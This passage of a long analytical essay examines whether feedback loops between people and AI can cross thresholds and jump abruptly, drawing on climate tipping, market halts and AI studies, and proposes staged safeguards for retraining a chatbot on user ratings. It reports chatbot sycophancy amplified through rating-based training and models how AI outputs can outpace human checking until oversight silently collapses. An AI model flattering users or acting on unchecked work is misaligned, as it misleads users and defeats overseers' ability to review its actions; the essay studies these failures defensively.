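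Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that public resistance could also damp these loops. In 2023, for example, American screenwriters went on strike partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also cites reactance, the urge people feel to restore a freedom they think is being taken away. But resistance does not necessarily make change smoother. Jedlička suggests that the expectation of very powerful AI could itself cause a sudden political break, which he calls a social singularity, before the technology arrives. His evidence is mostly historical analogy, and he admits that the timing and character of such a break are hard to predict.

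### Whether real loops reach a threshold

If a loop's gain can rise from below one to above it, the loop has a threshold. Even stabilising feedback has a threshold if corrections arrive late. It is therefore close to a mathematical certainty that such loops have thresholds, but this doesn't show that any particular loop will reach its threshold. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, for instance, advice from a flattering chatbot brought people's decisions closer together.

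A large system may also lack a single threshold because its parts differ. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a bundle of fibres under a growing load. When a fibre breaks, the others carry its share. If all the fibres are equally strong, the bundle collapses with hardly any warning. If their strengths vary widely, damage can build up gradually with no general collapse. If their strengths vary moderately, fibres break in larger and larger cascades as the collapse approaches.

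Suppose a bundle has 100 fibres, each able to carry 1 unit, and the intact fibres share the load equally. The bundle holds until the load passes 100, and then every fibre breaks. If the fibres' strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 2, half of them have broken by the time the load reaches 50, and the rest then fail together. The early breaks give warning, but the bundle can carry only half as much. Collapse disappears only if some fibres are far stronger than the rest. For example, if half the fibres survive each time the load per fibre quadruples, doubling the total load always leaves half of the remaining fibres intact.

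If organisations hand work to AI once enough of their competitors have, they would behave much like these fibres. Krueger and colleagues note the same structure in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's model of collective behaviour, in which people join in once enough others have. Hospitals, banks and schools differ greatly in how readily they would follow one another, which makes gradual change more likely.

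The best reply is that AI may make the parts more alike. Kolt and colleagues point out that many applications are built on the same few models, so a defect in one model can appear at once in every application that uses it. A thousand companies with different rules for adopting AI could still all depend on one supplier's update.

### From a threshold to a jump

Many thresholds produce no jump. Krueger and colleagues warn that "critical" in physics refers to extreme sensitivity near a transition, and that many critical transitions are continuous. A magnet gains its magnetism gradually as it cools below the critical temperature. An infection that gives no immunity can persist once each case causes more than one other. If each case causes 1.05 others, only about 5% of people are infected at any time in the standard model. Burtsev's model of AI research also changes smoothly at its threshold,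 and the risk of a delusional spiral rises gradually with a chatbot's sycophancy.

Even a real jump can be easy to undo. Water changes abruptly when it freezes, but warming the ice melts it. Nobody has shown that a loop between people and AI has the two stable states that would make a jump last.

#### Jumps in past technologies

History gives a rough idea of how often progress jumps. The research group AI Impacts examined 38 technological trends in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated 2020). It measured each jump by how many years earlier an advance came than it would have on the previous trend. Ten events, affecting 12 of the trends (32%), each brought more than a century of progress at once and clearly broke with the earlier trend.

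AI Impacts chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats 32% as a loose upper bound for technology in general. The only two AI trends, chess and image recognition, had no jump of more than ten years' progress, but the chess data end in 2018 and the image data in 2012, before today's large language models. AI Impacts also reviewed arguments that AGI would be an exception and found them uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

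Whether an event counts as a jump often depends on the measure:

| Event | Where it was a jump | Where it was not |
|---|---|---|
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message: 2,085 years early | Messages over about 1,400 words: slower than by ship |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size, if earlier growth was exponential: about 400 years early | Size, if earlier growth was already accelerating: 11 to 13 years early |
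| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of carrying a military load across the ocean: 351 years early | Airspeed: less than ten years early |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight: about 7,000 years early | Cost-effectiveness: no clear jump |

The flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Grace (2020) explains in *Discontinuous progress in history* that aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but their speed could not affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to cross it. By then they were about four times as fast as the best liner. She thinks someone who had tracked both the speed and range of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with intercontinental missiles.

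The *Great Eastern* is a reason for caution when applying the survey to feedback loops. A loop with a gain above one produces accelerating growth, and someone who expects acceleration will see no break in the trend, however fast the growth. Jumps also tended to coincide with lasting changes in growth rate. Of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, 14 had such a change at the same time as a jump. A low rate of jumps is therefore evidence against sudden breaks with the past, but not against very fast change.

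#### Sudden abilities in language models

The best-known claim of sudden change in AI itself is in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

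In 2023 Schaeffer and two colleagues argued that the jump comes from how performance is measured. Suppose an answer has five digits and a model gets each digit right with the same probability. As that probability rises from 50% to 70%, 90% and 98%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17%, 59% and 90%. The model improves steadily, but its score on a test that gives no credit for partly correct answers stays low at first and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, the improvement in arithmetic looked smooth.

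Berti and colleagues doubt that partial credit measures arithmetic well. If the right answer is 9724, a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Later studies also found sharp gains that did not depend on all-or-nothing scoring. Du and colleagues still found jumps when they tested models of three sizes with two smooth measures. According to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), Du's team linked the jumps to a critical level of the model's error in predicting text during training. However, Sun and Wang compared more than 5,700 models on twelve benchmarks and found no sharp transition on any of them.

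*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests how both sets of results could be right. The researchers trained many small models of the same size, changing only the random numbers used in training. On some tasks, the models fell into two groups, one that had learned the task well and one that had not. As Berti and colleagues explain, the chance of landing in the successful group rises smoothly with size, but performance in a single series of models can jump when the series moves from one group to the other. Averages over many models therefore hide jumps that individual developers see. A company that trains one flagship model at a time could be surprised even if the field as a whole progresses smoothly.

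All-or-nothing scoring can also be the right measure for someone deciding whether to delegate. If a job has 50 steps and one mistake ruins it, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 8% of jobs correctly. At 99% it finishes 61%, and at 99.9% it finishes 95%. Many employers could therefore hand over the job at about the same time after a small gain in reliability.

These studies varied the size or training of a model, not how people responded to it, so none of them tested a closed loop. A sudden new ability might push a loop across its threshold, but it is not evidence that the loop would then change abruptly.

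### Noticing in time

Kolt and colleagues argue that waiting for good evidence can let a spreading harm grow much larger. A harm that doubles every week is about a thousand times as large after ten weeks, while ten weeks of precautions are only about ten times as burdensome as one week. They compare this to a pandemic, in which border closures work best before anyone knows how bad the disease is.

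The comparison assumes that the gain is above one, but people can rarely tell this from early measurements. If the gain is below one, the precautions would achieve little. Whether to act early therefore depends on how bad the change would be if the gain is above one, and on how easily people could undo the precaution.

People have reversed several sudden changes. OpenAI restored the old GPT-4o within days, and Cursor's staff changed a reward after they saw the share of responses with edits falling. In the flash crash, an automatic pause came before the market's recovery. In each case, people or machines were already monitoring something that quickly showed the trouble, and there was a previous state to return to. A profession that lost its skills would have no saved copy to restore, as OpenAI had of the old model. These cases are good evidence that people can undo sudden changes, but weak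 evidence that they could undo a jump with hysteresis, because none of the three showed any.

Jedlička similarly points out that societies have often corrected themselves after disruptive inventions, but only those that did are still around to serve as examples. Some harms also become clear only once a technology is entrenched, as with fossil fuels and climate change.

A system can show signs of instability before it crosses a threshold. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) explains that a system's response to random noise carries information about its stability. In a simple loop that receives a random shock on every trip, the typical swing is 1.2 times the size of a shock at a gain of 0.5, 2.3 times at 0.9 and 7.1 times at 0.99. Growing swings could therefore alert an observer if the gain rises slowly and someone is recording the right quantity.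 But a company that replaces a model overnight may push the gain past one before anyone can measure a swing.

### Losing influence without a jump

Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose control of their future without any sudden leap in AI capabilities. They start from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Consumers have money because employers need their labour, and governments listen to citizens partly because they need taxes and soldiers. Oil-rich states depend less on taxing their citizens, so they have less need to listen to them.

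If AI did most of the work, this dependence would weaken even if every AI system did what its owner asked. Voting and consumer choice would continue but have less influence. People might stay rich at first, through investments or government payments, while losing their say in what the economy produces. At the extreme, they might no longer be able to afford land, energy or food.

Kulveit and colleagues respond to the objection that people would notice the problem and use one institution to correct another. They argue that this can just move the problem from one institution to another. If a government taxes AI companies and supports everyone who has lost a job, citizens depend on the state for their income, and the state no longer depends on taxing what they earn. Companies that profit from AI can also use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.

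Jedlička objects that this account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and treats people as onlookers. The objection is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss institutions correcting one another and give reasons to expect those corrections to fail. But they say much less about strikes, protest movements and open conflict, beyond noting that AI-run police and armies could suppress them. Their argument is also conceptual, and the one long data series they cite for the economy shows labour's share of US income staying at around 60% for over a century, so by that measure the drift had not begun.

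#### Can slow drift end in a threshold?

If people can reverse the loss of influence at first and cannot do so later, there must be a point of no return in between. A small model with invented numbers shows how it could arise. Let h be the share of influence that people hold, from 0 to 1. Competition takes influence away at a steady rate p. People win some back at a rate that depends both on how much influence they still have and on how much they have lost:

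h′ = h(1 − h) − p

| Pressure p | Level at which influence settles | Level below which it drains away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.26 | none | any level |

The system has a threshold and hysteresis, but its collapse is slow. As the pressure rises slowly to 0.25, people's influence falls gradually to one half. Above 0.25, there is no level at which influence can settle, and it falls to zero. If time is measured in years, the fall from one half to zero takes about 14 years at a pressure of 0.26, so nobody living through it would see an abrupt event. But after the first eight years, influence would be below 0.40, and returning the pressure to 0.24 would no longer stop the fall.

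Drift can also make a sudden collapse easier to trigger. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, proposes that many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecurity and loss of trust, could weaken society until a modest shock brings it down. The table shows the same effect. At a pressure of 0.09, a shock would have to remove 0.80 of people's influence to start the final decline, but at 0.24 a loss of 0.20 is enough.

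*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies both ideas as gradual loss of control, but they imply different warning signs. If Kasirzadeh is right, an important sign would be that institutions take longer to recover from ordinary shocks. On Kulveit and colleagues' account, there may be no shock to recover from, so monitoring would have to track how much governments and companies still depend on people.

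## Which abrupt changes slowness can prevent

Going slowly prevents some abrupt changes, postpones others and makes a few more likely. The effect depends on what drives the system out of its stable state. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes. Conditions may cross a threshold at which the stable state disappears, as happened in the office whose staff suddenly took up an AI tool. Random disturbances may push the system out of a stable state that still exists. Or, in rate-induced tipping, the stable state may survive but move too fast for the system to follow. A real system can combine all three.

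### Conditions that change too fast

Ashwin and colleagues' simplest example of rate-induced tipping is

x′ = (x + λ)² − μ

where λ is a condition that rises at a steady rate r, and μ is a fixed positive number. As an invented illustration, let λ be the amount of AI-written work that reaches a school, and −x how far the school has adapted its teaching and exams. The sum x + λ is then the pressure on the school. If μ is 1, the school does not adapt at a pressure of −1, because it has no need to. It adapts fastest, at a speed of 1, when the pressure is 0. At a pressure of 1 it is too overwhelmed to adapt, and above that it loses ground.

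If λ stops at any value while the pressure is below 1, the pressure returns to −1. The school therefore has a stable state at every level of AI use, so no level is a threshold and only the rate of increase matters. When λ rises at 0.9, the pressure climbs to −0.32 and stays there, so the school lags but falls no further behind. When λ rises at 1.1, it rises faster than the school can adapt, and the pressure grows without limit.

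| Rate r | Pressure while λ keeps rising | How far λ can rise before stopping comes too late |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at −0.71 | No limit |
| 0.9 | Settles at −0.32 | No limit |
| 1.1 | Grows without limit | 8.8 |
| 2 | Grows without limit | 3.1 |
| 10 | Grows without limit | 2.1 |

A total rise of less than 2 is harmless at any speed, so slowness matters only for larger changes. The safe rate also depends on where the school starts. If a shock has already raised the pressure to 0.5, the critical rate drops from 1 to 0.75, and at a pressure of 0.8 it is 0.36. A speed limit may therefore be too high for an institution already under pressure, even if it is safe for others.

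*Failure to track a stable AMOC state under rapid climate change* (van Westen, Börner and Dijkstra, 2026) shows the same effect in a much more detailed model, a climate simulation that includes the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north. Carbon dioxide was raised to about four times its pre-industrial level at three speeds. At 0.5 parts per million a year, the circulation survived to the end of the run, when the world was 5.5 °C warmer. At 2.5 and 5 parts per million a year, it began to collapse at about 2 °C of warming. Carbon dioxide is now rising by about 2.6 parts per million a year. Slow warming gave the deep ocean time to become lighter along with the surface, so water kept sinking in the north. Under fast warming, the surface became lighter first and the sinking stopped.

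The three runs followed the same path at different speeds, so comparing them isolates the effect of speed unusually well. But the runs used only one climate model, and the fresh water that the researchers added to the North Atlantic to correct a bias also brought the circulation closer to collapse. The researchers do not know whether the collapsed state would last.

When an abrupt change happens because conditions shift too fast, a low enough limit on their rate of change prevents it entirely. To set such a limit for AI, someone would have to measure the fastest an institution can adapt, which is harder than measuring how much AI it uses.

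### Thresholds that slowness only postpones

If a stable state disappears at a certain level, approaching that level slowly does not preserve the state. In Park and colleagues' model of skill loss, the skilled state disappears once AI matches an expert, whether that takes two years or twenty. Slower progress would give people time to notice the decline and either stop before the threshold or change the conditions that create it, but if they do neither, the same collapse happens later.

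Once conditions have passed a threshold, speed becomes an advantage. The system takes time to leave its old position, and it may recover if people restore the earlier conditions quickly enough. Ritchie, Karabacak and Sieber (2017), in *Inverse-square law between time and amplitude for crossing tipping thresholds*, worked out when such an overshoot is survivable. Ritchie, Clarke and colleagues (2021), in *Overshooting Tipping Point Thresholds in A Changing Climate*, state the rule as

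χ < 16·(τ/t)²

Here t is the time that conditions spend above the threshold, and τ is the system's recovery time, measured at the level to which conditions will return. The overshoot χ is the peak height above the threshold divided by the distance from that final level to the threshold. If an overshoot lasts four recovery times, χ can be at most 1, so conditions can rise as far above the threshold as the final level is below it. Doubling the time divides the permitted height by four, so if the overshoot lasts eight recovery times, χ can be at most 1/4.

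The 2021 study applied this to a simple model of the Atlantic circulation with an assumed threshold of 4 °C of warming. In one run, warming exceeded the threshold by 1 °C and took about 3,500 years to come back down to 1.5 °C. The circulation fell to less than a quarter of its strength and did not recover. In another run, warming exceeded the threshold by 2 °C, but the circulation recovered because warming came back down within 1,150 years.

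How long people have to bring a system back below its threshold depends on how fast the system changes. In models, melting ice and the Atlantic circulation could stay above their thresholds for centuries without tipping, but the Indian monsoon and the Amazon forest could do so for only decades or years. A profession's skills would probably allow a long overshoot, as the ice does, while a market run by algorithms would allow almost none. Once a system is above its threshold, a safeguard that slows every change equally, including withdrawals, would be harmful because it would prolong the overshoot.

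The rule is limited because it assumes that conditions rise and fall along a smooth, symmetrical curve and change slowly compared with the system. *Constraining safe and unsafe overshoots in saddle-node bifurcations* (2024) finds that the safe limit for short overshoots is much lower than the rule suggests. The office example shows why. With no outside pressure, the office's recovery time is 0.5. For an overshoot of that length, the rule would permit a peak pressure that exceeds the threshold by 16 times the threshold's value. That pressure would move the staff by about 2, which would take them past the unstable state, only 1 away.

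The 2021 study also treated each part of the climate separately and warned that links between parts could lower the overall threshold. Sinet, Delmeire and colleagues have since begun to study such links in *A Criterion for Safe Overshoot in Coupled Tipping Systems* (2026), including cases where a change in one part temporarily pushes another over its threshold. Planning a safe overshoot also requires knowing where the threshold is. In Mongabay's *Reversing warming quickly could prevent worst climate change effects* (2021), the researcher Steven Lade worries that people could misread the result as permission to delay action.

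### Lingering near a threshold

Random disturbances can push a system out of a stable state before conditions reach any threshold, and slowness then adds to the risk. For example, a smaller shock can make the office's staff change sides when outside pressure is close to 0.385 than when there is none. The next table gives the average time until random disturbances alone make the staff change sides. It uses a standard approximation and assumes that the disturbances typically move the staff 0.07 from rest when there is no pressure.

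| Outside pressure | Average wait, in the model's time units |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 billion |
| 0.20 | 21,000 |
| 0.25 | 1,100 |
| 0.30 | 100 |

If the managers hold the pressure at 0.30 for 10 time units, the chance of a jump is about 9%. If they hold it there for 100, perhaps to study the effects before going further, the chance rises to about 60%. At 0.20, the chance over the same 100 units is only about 0.5%. A careful manager should therefore pause well short of the suspected threshold, because a slow advance right up to it keeps the system for a long time where a jump is most likely.

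The 2017 analysis by Ritchie and colleagues confirms this for overshoots. Random disturbances can tip a system even if conditions turn back before the threshold, and tipping is almost certain if conditions pass close to the threshold slowly enough.

A large population has some protection because random fluctuations average out. But in the opinion model of Ma and colleagues, this protection fades as the population approaches its critical point, where the danger is greatest.

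### Seeing a threshold coming

A slow approach is more useful if people can tell that they are getting close. The main method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of a system to recover more slowly from small disturbances as its stable state weakens. If a system recovers at rate k, the correlation between one measurement and the next, a time Δt later, is about

a = exp(−k·Δt)

With measurements one time unit apart, the correlation between successive measurements is 0.37 at a recovery rate of 1 and 0.90 at a rate of 0.1. The correlation is higher when recovery is slower because most of each disturbance remains when the next one arrives. This also makes the swings larger.

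In the office, the recovery rate falls from 2 without pressure to 0.86 at a pressure of 0.30 and 0.19 at 0.38. Over the same pressures, the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.43 and then 0.83. At 0.38 the staff still lean clearly against the tool, so someone who watched only their average opinion could easily miss the danger.

Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues (2009), in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*, proposed that early-warning signs might be general, appearing in ecosystems, financial markets and the climate. They also wrote that it is extremely difficult to predict a threshold before a system reaches it. Lenton (2011) reports that researchers had found slowing down before abrupt transitions in climate model output and records of past climates.

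The best experimental evidence comes from *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts* (2011), a whole-lake experiment in which researchers added top predators over three years to destabilise the food web and monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. Warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete, which is strong evidence that they can occur outside computer simulations. However, the researchers knew they were causing a shift, and the signs appeared while the food web was already reorganising, so the experiment does not show that a manager would have had a year to prevent the change.

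#### False alarms

An observer without that knowledge must decide how large a rise in correlation or variation justifies an alarm. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, simulated the trade-off between missed events and false alarms. When they set the alarm to catch 90% of real approaches to a threshold, the false-alarm rate was 49% with one method and 55% with another. If 5 of 100 monitored systems were approaching a threshold, an observer at the 49% rate would catch four or five of them but also get about 47 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in ten would be real.

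Testing warning signals only on systems that collapsed can make the signals look more reliable than they are, because some of those systems will have collapsed by chance. To collapse by chance, a system must first drift steadily towards the tipping point, and that drift also makes successive measurements resemble each other. In simulations for *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012), systems chosen because they had collapsed showed the usual warning patterns even though their underlying conditions had not been moving towards a threshold. A fair test must also include systems that survived.

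#### Changes without warning

Whether slowing down precedes an abrupt change depends on the cause. *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments* (2010) argues that slowing down will precede an extinction if worsening conditions push a population over a threshold, and that the cause of a decline is therefore central to predicting extinction. A jump caused by noise can happen while the recovery rate stays constant, because the stable state has not weakened.

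A resilience test run during a pause can miss the danger of rate-induced tipping. If the school stopped the inflow of AI-written work to test itself, it would measure a recovery rate of 2 at every level of AI use. With the inflow rising at 0.9, the rate is only 0.63. The school could therefore look healthy in the test even if the next faster rise were about to overwhelm it, so it would have to measure its recovery while the change was under way.

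Recovery from one kind of shock may also be weak evidence that a system will recover from another. Dakos (2011) describes in *Expecting the Unexpected* how Caribbean coral reefs, stressed by overfishing and pollution for two decades, appeared to recover from a hurricane in 1981 as they had from many before it. A disease then killed almost all the sea urchins that ate the reefs' algae, so the algae took over and the corals collapsed.

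Ashwin and colleagues point out that the method also assumes conditions drift much more slowly than the system recovers, which there is no general reason to expect. A system that recovers at a rate of 0.1 takes about ten time units to lose most of a disturbance, so an observer needs records many times longer than that to estimate the rate well. An AI system that changes several times a day, as Cursor's does, may become a different system before the records are long enough.

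Signs specific to one system can be clearer than general ones. In van Westen and colleagues' simulations, a measure of heat and fresh water exchanged at the ocean's surface changed sign when collapse began in the fast runs, but not in the slow run. Using this measure requires a detailed understanding of what sustains the circulation, and it marks the beginning of a collapse more than it predicts one. Where the threshold is unknown, Rocha and colleagues recommend adaptive management, in which managers make limited changes, monitor the result and revise their plans. Fisheries do this when they reset catch limits using new counts of fish.

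### Measuring thresholds in AI systems

Some researchers have begun to look for such thresholds in AI systems. Nilayam and Nayak (2026), in *QUIVER*, studied pipelines in which language-model calls pass their results along a chain. They measured how much a change in one step's output alters later outputs, and how large a change must be before the pipeline takes a different path, for example by skipping a search or running an extra step. They measured the size of a change as a distance between outputs, which is 0 when the outputs are identical. A difference in one yes-or-no field counts as 1 for that field.

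The main example was a business assistant in commercial use. One step rewords the user's question, another finds documents, a planner chooses what to do next, and a composer writes the answer. The researchers ran 500 queries three times each, with settings meant to make the results repeatable. The assistant still took a different path in 12.9% of comparisons between runs of the same query. The smallest difference in the planner's output that accompanied a change of path was 0.102.

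They then changed the instructions for the rewording step, and the path changed in 37.5% of the comparisons. They put that step's threshold at about 0.25, but this is an upper limit based on sparse data, since most of their changes to the instructions caused differences of around 0.7. The experiment also casts doubt on 0.102 as a safety limit for the planner. In a typical case, a reworded question led to a different set of documents, and the planner's output then changed by only about 0.01 overall. That difference included a switch from one category to another, which was enough to redirect the assistant.

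This behaviour was not visible in the averages. By the time a change in the reworded question reached the document search, it had grown by a factor of 1.13 on average, which suggests mild amplification. But the median change shrank to 0.65 of its original size, and a minority grew by a factor of up to about seven. On a public question-answering pipeline without branches, the path never changed in 1,500 comparisons, although the answers varied.

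Nilayam and Nayak's results show that engineers can measure sudden switches in a working AI product. But the researchers measured thresholds in only one of the products they studied, and they say the sensitivities need measuring again after any large change to its instructions, model or index. Each threshold is the size of a disturbance within a single run. It is closer to the distance between a stable and an unstable state than to a level of AI use at which a whole regime changes. The runs did not include users who changed their behaviour in response. Slowing the rollout of a new instruction would not stop it from redirecting the assistant, but introducing one small change at a time would help engineers find out which one redirected it.

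#### An alarm that never sounds

Van Rooyen (2026), in *First-Order Recoverability Collapse in Self-Referential Information Decoders*, models a different danger, in which an AI system produces work faster than anyone can check it. Each output joins a queue for checking. If the check is not finished by a deadline, the system acts on the output anyway, and this creates more work that also needs checking. The total load x settles where

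x = ℓ + α·x·exp(−(1 − x)·θ)

Both x and the outside load ℓ are fractions of the checkers' capacity. The deadline θ is a multiple of the average checking time, and α is the number of new items that each unchecked output creates. The exponential term is the share of items that miss the deadline.

Without feedback (α = 0), the ratio of unchecked to checked actions gives ample warning. With a deadline of one average checking time, the ratio is 1.5 when the checkers are busy 50% of the time, 9.5 at 90% and about 100 at 99%. An operator might reasonably set an alarm at 5. But if each unchecked output creates one new item, the stable state disappears when outside work takes up only 20% of capacity and the total load is 56%. The ratio at that moment is 1.8, so the alarm does not sound before the system jumps to a state in which it checks nothing in time. At this level of feedback, reducing the outside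 work does not bring the system back. Operators have to clear the backlog or stop unchecked outputs from creating more work.

Slowness has mixed effects in this model. With α at 0.5, lengthening the deadline from one checking time to eight raises the outside load the system can handle from 50% of capacity to 72%. But the system passes its limit smoothly with the short deadline, whereas with the long one it collapses abruptly and recovers only when the load falls below 50%. Delaying the new work that unchecked outputs create helps more clearly. In simulations with a deadline of five checking times and immediate reuse, the system collapsed at an outside load of about 50%, well below the 65% the equation predicts. Adding a delay made the simulation match the equation, because new work no longer arrived during the same congestion that had produced it.

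Slower recovery and larger swings should still precede the collapse, but van Rooyen warns that a single system may jump before anyone has enough data to detect these signs. They are more reliable far from the threshold, or when an operator combines data from many systems that share the work. In the simulations, groups of up to four lasted about 12,000 average checking times before a chance collapse, while groups of sixteen all survived for the full 200,000.

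The model has had one physical test, on a computer program that solved systems of linear equations. Van Rooyen gave the tasks real deadlines and made each late task create new tasks at a chosen rate. In eight runs, the program collapsed when outside work reached 69 to 80% of capacity. His calculation from the program's measured speed gave 80%. In the run he describes in detail, it recovered only after the load had fallen to about 16%, because it first had to clear a backlog of up to 18,000 tasks.

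In the test, the predicted jump still occurred with the irregular timing of a real machine. Van Rooyen built the feedback into the program, so the test does not show that AI systems contain it. He proposes repeating the measurement on commercial AI agents, whose logs could show how often they reuse unchecked work and whether they do so more when the queue is long.

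## Safeguards that slow the closing of a loop

A go-slow safeguard limits how fast, how strongly or how widely people close a feedback loop, so that they can observe it and reverse it. Worley's moratorium would have prevented some loops from closing. Most other measures let a loop close but change one of its properties.

| What changes | Examples | Helps against | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
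| Gain | Giving user ratings less weight in training; rejecting bad changes | Disturbances that amplify themselves | Companies rarely measure gain |
| Delay | Waiting periods; trading halts | Growth too fast for people to follow | The gain stays the same |
| Number of connections | Filtering AI text out of training data; using different models for different jobs | Errors that spread between systems | Indirect connections are easy to miss |
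| Speed of rollout | Releasing a version to 1% of users, then 10% | Conditions that change faster than people can adapt | Only postpones a threshold that lies at a fixed level |
| Ability to reverse | Keeping old versions; practising without AI | Jumps with hysteresis | Beliefs and skills may not return with the software |

A rule can look strict and achieve little if it slows a loop without lowering its gain. If a loop has a gain of 1.2, making each trip take twice as long halves the growth rate, but the growth continues. If reviewers instead reject one change in three, the gain drops to 0.8 and the loop settles.

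Cutting a connection stabilises a loop only if the connection is part of that loop. The two companies that each filtered out their own model's text would break the loop between them if either also filtered out the other's text. Kolt and colleagues expect AI systems with few links to other systems to pose less severe risks. They doubt that manual oversight can keep up with a tool used by very many organisations. They think automated checks may become necessary, despite their shortcomings.

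### Closing one loop in stages

Suppose a company wants to start retraining its chatbot on users' ratings. It could close the loop in five stages. The numbers in this example are invented.

#### Map the loop

The company first lists every route by which an answer can influence a later version. Ratings are the obvious one, but saved conversations may also enter the training data, and users may post answers on websites that the company later collects. Staff may choose between versions by how long people keep chatting. For each route, the company records how long the influence takes and who can shut the route off.

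The map should show where routes meet. OpenAI tested the parts of its April 2025 update separately, and they may have caused trouble only in combination. A memory feature needs its own entry because it can carry the effects of a bad version into conversations with the version that replaces it.

#### Keep some users outside it

Before changing anything, the company randomly picks a group of users who will keep the current version and whose ratings will never enter training. News, seasons and new features elsewhere affect these users as much as everyone else, so any difference that develops between them and other users is probably due to the loop. Qiu and colleagues had no such group in their year of ChatGPT conversations, which is one reason they could not say why diversity fell.

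The group can be small compared with a popular chatbot's user base. With about 39,000 people in each group being compared, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point in a share near 50%. These users can also compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, and the loop has had less chance to shape their taste.

The separation weakens over time because people outside the loop talk to people inside it and use other chatbots, so the measured difference will tend to understate the effect. People outside the loop also miss any real improvements, so the company should let them leave that group, even though the comparison becomes less reliable if the most dissatisfied leave first.

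#### Measure the gain with a small change

The company changes the chatbot for another random group so that 12% of its answers flatter the user instead of 10%. It then trains one copy of the model on this group's ratings and a second copy on ratings from users who saw the ordinary version. If the first copy flatters the user in 11.4% of its answers and the second in 10%, the initial increase of 2 percentage points has led to an increase of 1.4 points in the newly trained model, so the gain is 1.4 divided by 2, or 0.7.

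Training is partly random, so even two copies trained on the same ratings will differ a little. The company would need several copies of each kind to tell a gain of 0.7 from one of 1.1.

It should also measure more than one trait. Suppose the chatbot's air of certainty has a gain of 0.6 on its own, extra flattery raises certainty in the next version by 0.3 times as much, and extra certainty raises flattery by 0.5 times as much. The spectral radius is then 1.04, so the two traits together amplify themselves, although each would pass a separate test.

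Such a test misses slow effects, since users might take months to become more confident. It also can't show whether a loop that damps small disturbances would amplify large ones, as can happen when a pilot's controls reach their top speed. Repeating the test with a larger change, on informed volunteers, would partly address this second problem.

#### Raise the coupling in steps

The company can now increase the weight of ratings in the training reward. Suppose the gain of 0.7 came from a trial in which ratings made up half of the reward, and that gain rises in proportion to this share. A constant push, such as raters' preference for agreement, would then have these effects:

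| Share of reward from ratings | Gain | Final effect, in multiples of the push | Updates until 90% of it has appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 25% | 0.35 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 65% | 0.91 | 11 | 25 |

The last step is smaller than the one before it but more than triples the final effect, which also takes far longer to judge. A company that updates its model five times a year would need five years to see most of the effect, so the company can't test a high gain by waiting for the result. It would do better to set a maximum gain well below one and accept that ratings will have less influence.

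Before each step, the company writes down what would make it stop. The stopping point has to allow for growth during the response. If the company can tolerate a rise of L, the gain might be as high as g, and d updates will go out before a correction takes effect, it has to act when the rise reaches

L/g^d

Suppose a developer can tolerate an increase in flattery of 10 percentage points and needs two updates to respond. It must act when the increase reaches 6.9 points if each update might multiply the increase by 1.2, and at 2.5 points if each update might double it. If the developer could respond within one update, those thresholds would rise to 8.3 and 5 points, which would mean fewer false alarms.

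In a fast loop, a program has to apply the rule. At Cursor's fastest pace, about ten updates fit into a weekend, so a fault with a gain of 1.2 per update could grow just over sixfold before staff returned on Monday.

#### Rehearse the return

Finally, the company practises rolling back an update by restoring the old version for some users, timing the process, and checking that the old model still works with current tools and stored memories. A rollback should not need the same slow approval as a release. If every change, including a rollback, must wait two weeks, the formula above requires a much lower stopping point.

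OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its GPT-4o update showed that a company can reverse a change to its software. To learn whether users' beliefs also revert, OpenAI could restore the old version for a random half of its test users and follow both halves for several months. If the beliefs of the users who were switched back came to resemble those of users kept outside the loop, the change had no lasting effect. If their beliefs remained different, the company would have evidence of hysteresis while only a few people were affected.

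### Trading halts

US stock exchanges have used stop conditions of this kind since the crash of October 1987. Under the rules in force since 2013, trading in all shares stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After 3:25 p.m., only the 20% rule applies.

The market-wide halt was not triggered in the flash crash of 2010, because it then required a 10% fall in the Dow and the index fell slightly less. The five-second pause that preceded the recovery came from a separate rule for one futures contract. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% rule stopped trading on four days. The index did not fall 13% on any of those days, but nobody can know how far it would have fallen without the halts.

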